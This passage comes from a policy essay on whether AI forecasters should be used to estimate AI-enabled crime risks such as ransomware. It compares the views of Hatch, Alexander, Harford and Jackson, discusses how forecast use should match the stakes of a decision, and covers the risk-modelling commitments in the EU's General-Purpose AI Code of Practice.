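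Total losses are still useful for testing forecasts. If a forecaster predicts that AI will double ransomware losses and the total stays flat for two years, the forecast was wrong whatever AI's share of the losses, unless losses from other ransomware fell sharply. Comparing insurance claims with police records can also help estimate how many victims appear in neither, although the estimate will be too low if insurers require a police report.

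Victims and companies have reasons not to report AI misuse. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop pointed to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs because airlines hesitated to share data directly with their regulator. A similar neutral body could collect reports about AI misuse. Some participants also wanted legal protection for companies that disclose a risk in good faith before they have fixed it.

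### Four positions on using AI forecasters

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for combining superforecasters with AI rather than choosing between them. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch expects AI to do very well where data are plentiful and conditions are stable. Hatch argues that data are sparse in policy, new technology and strategic risk, and that choosing the question is often half the work there. Hatch wants superforecasters and AI systems to answer the same questions at the same time with the same information, and says no AI company has accepted the invitation to do so. The Metaculus tournament comes close to this, but Hatch objects that its professionals do not use Good Judgment's team method.

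Forecasting AI misuse fits Hatch's description of a hard case, so his argument deserves weight even though Good Judgment sells human forecasts. But people won't necessarily forecast better than AI when data are sparse. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028. That July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI had probably matched the superforecasters. Although matching them falls short of beating them, AI progressed faster than the survey forecast suggested.

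Alexander would use AI forecasters widely and test how their skill declines on less familiar kinds of questions, including those about AI itself. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, so the alternative to an AI forecast is often no forecast. Alexander also describes a method for causal questions, such as whether releasing a model would increase attacks. A forecaster could estimate the outcome under every combination of the other factors that matter. Ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations, far too many for people to work through but feasible for an AI. No study has tested how well this works, and if the model makes the same error about criminals every time, all 1,024 estimates will be wrong in the same direction.

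Hatch and Alexander disagree mostly about what to do before the tests exist. Alexander's approach seems better for low-stakes decisions that an insurer can reverse, because using the forecasts also produces the record needed to judge them. But the lack of a record is a good reason to wait when nobody can undo the decision.

Jackson and colleagues want several risk models with different assumptions, human oversight of AI-made estimates, and updates whenever the evidence changes substantially, for example when a developer releases a much more capable system. They point out that two models can disagree about yearly damage and still agree on which defence would prevent the most harm. A hospital choosing between better backups and staff training may need only the ranking of those defences. But agreement on the ranking is weak evidence if both models' assumptions came from the same language model.

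In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) raises a different concern, that people who hand over forecasting lose what they would have learned from doing it. Harford compares this with having an AI write an essay, which may be excellent even though the person who asked for it has not thought the subject through. Hospital managers who estimate how long they could operate without their computers, for example, may discover that nobody knows where the paper forms are, which they would not have learned from an AI forecast of 30%.

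This is an argument for people doing some of the forecasting, though not all of it, even if AI becomes more accurate. The managers could work through the two or three scenarios that matter most and leave the monthly updates to an AI.

### Matching the use to the consequence

How good a forecast has to be depends on what happens if it is wrong. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that rough estimates from risk models may be enough to set priorities, but that setting a limit on acceptable risk may require cautious assumptions and an upper bound.

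AI forecasters are well suited to drawing up questions and early warnings, because people can discard a poor question and a false alarm usually costs little. Suppose an extra check of a hospital's backups costs $20,000 and would prevent a $1 million loss. The check is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 2%, so forecasts of 10% and 30% lead to the same decision. The main danger is an attack that the AI never lists. Crime investigators should therefore write their own list before they see the AI's.

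Mistakes in allocating investigators do more harm, because they affect the records that later forecasts use. A provider can assign most of its investigators according to the AI's forecast and keep a few on fixed assignments. In the earlier example, ten investigators worked on hacking and fraud, which were equally common. If one always worked on hacking and another always on fraud, those two would each keep finding ten cases a quarter, even if the forecast sent the other eight to hacking. The provider would lose some efficiency but could see from their equal counts that the forecast was wrong.

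AI forecasts are weakest when a developer is deciding whether to release a model. Suppose the developer will release it only if the chance of a catastrophe is below one in 1,000. Showing this from experience alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 3,000 comparable releases without a catastrophe. No forecaster, human or AI, has such a record, and an AI forecaster may also share blind spots with the model under review. A high AI estimate is a good reason to investigate further, but a low one shouldn't count as evidence of safety unless tests and outside experts support it.

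Under this rule, false alarms would delay useful models. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could repair their software, and withholding it from everyone would have denied them that help. Developers can often choose a limited release like this, which also provides evidence for the next decision.

A person should remain responsible for the decision. In Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting*, Juliette Kayyem wants prediction to go "up to the point of decision" and human judgement to take over. This protects against acting on an unexamined forecast only if the person has enough time and information to disagree with it.

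### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The European Commission published the Code in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Code's safety chapter applies to developers whose models pose systemic risk. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, these developers commit to modelling each such risk and estimating its likelihood and severity. The risk modelling should help them decide which tests to run on the model, and they should use findings from monitoring after release to update the analysis. They can draw on sources such as incident databases and expert advice.

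The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), often calls for methods that are "at least the state of the art". It allows less advanced methods that can conclusively rule out systemic risk. Jackson and colleagues report that experts have not agreed on what counts as the state of the art in risk modelling.

The Code seems to have no specific rule on estimates made by AI systems, so a developer could submit estimates from simulated experts but would have to defend the method as state of the art. The strongest objection would be the lack of outcomes to check the estimates against. The Commission could make these estimates easier to judge by asking developers to disclose which model produced each one, what instructions and evidence it received, and what human reviewers changed.
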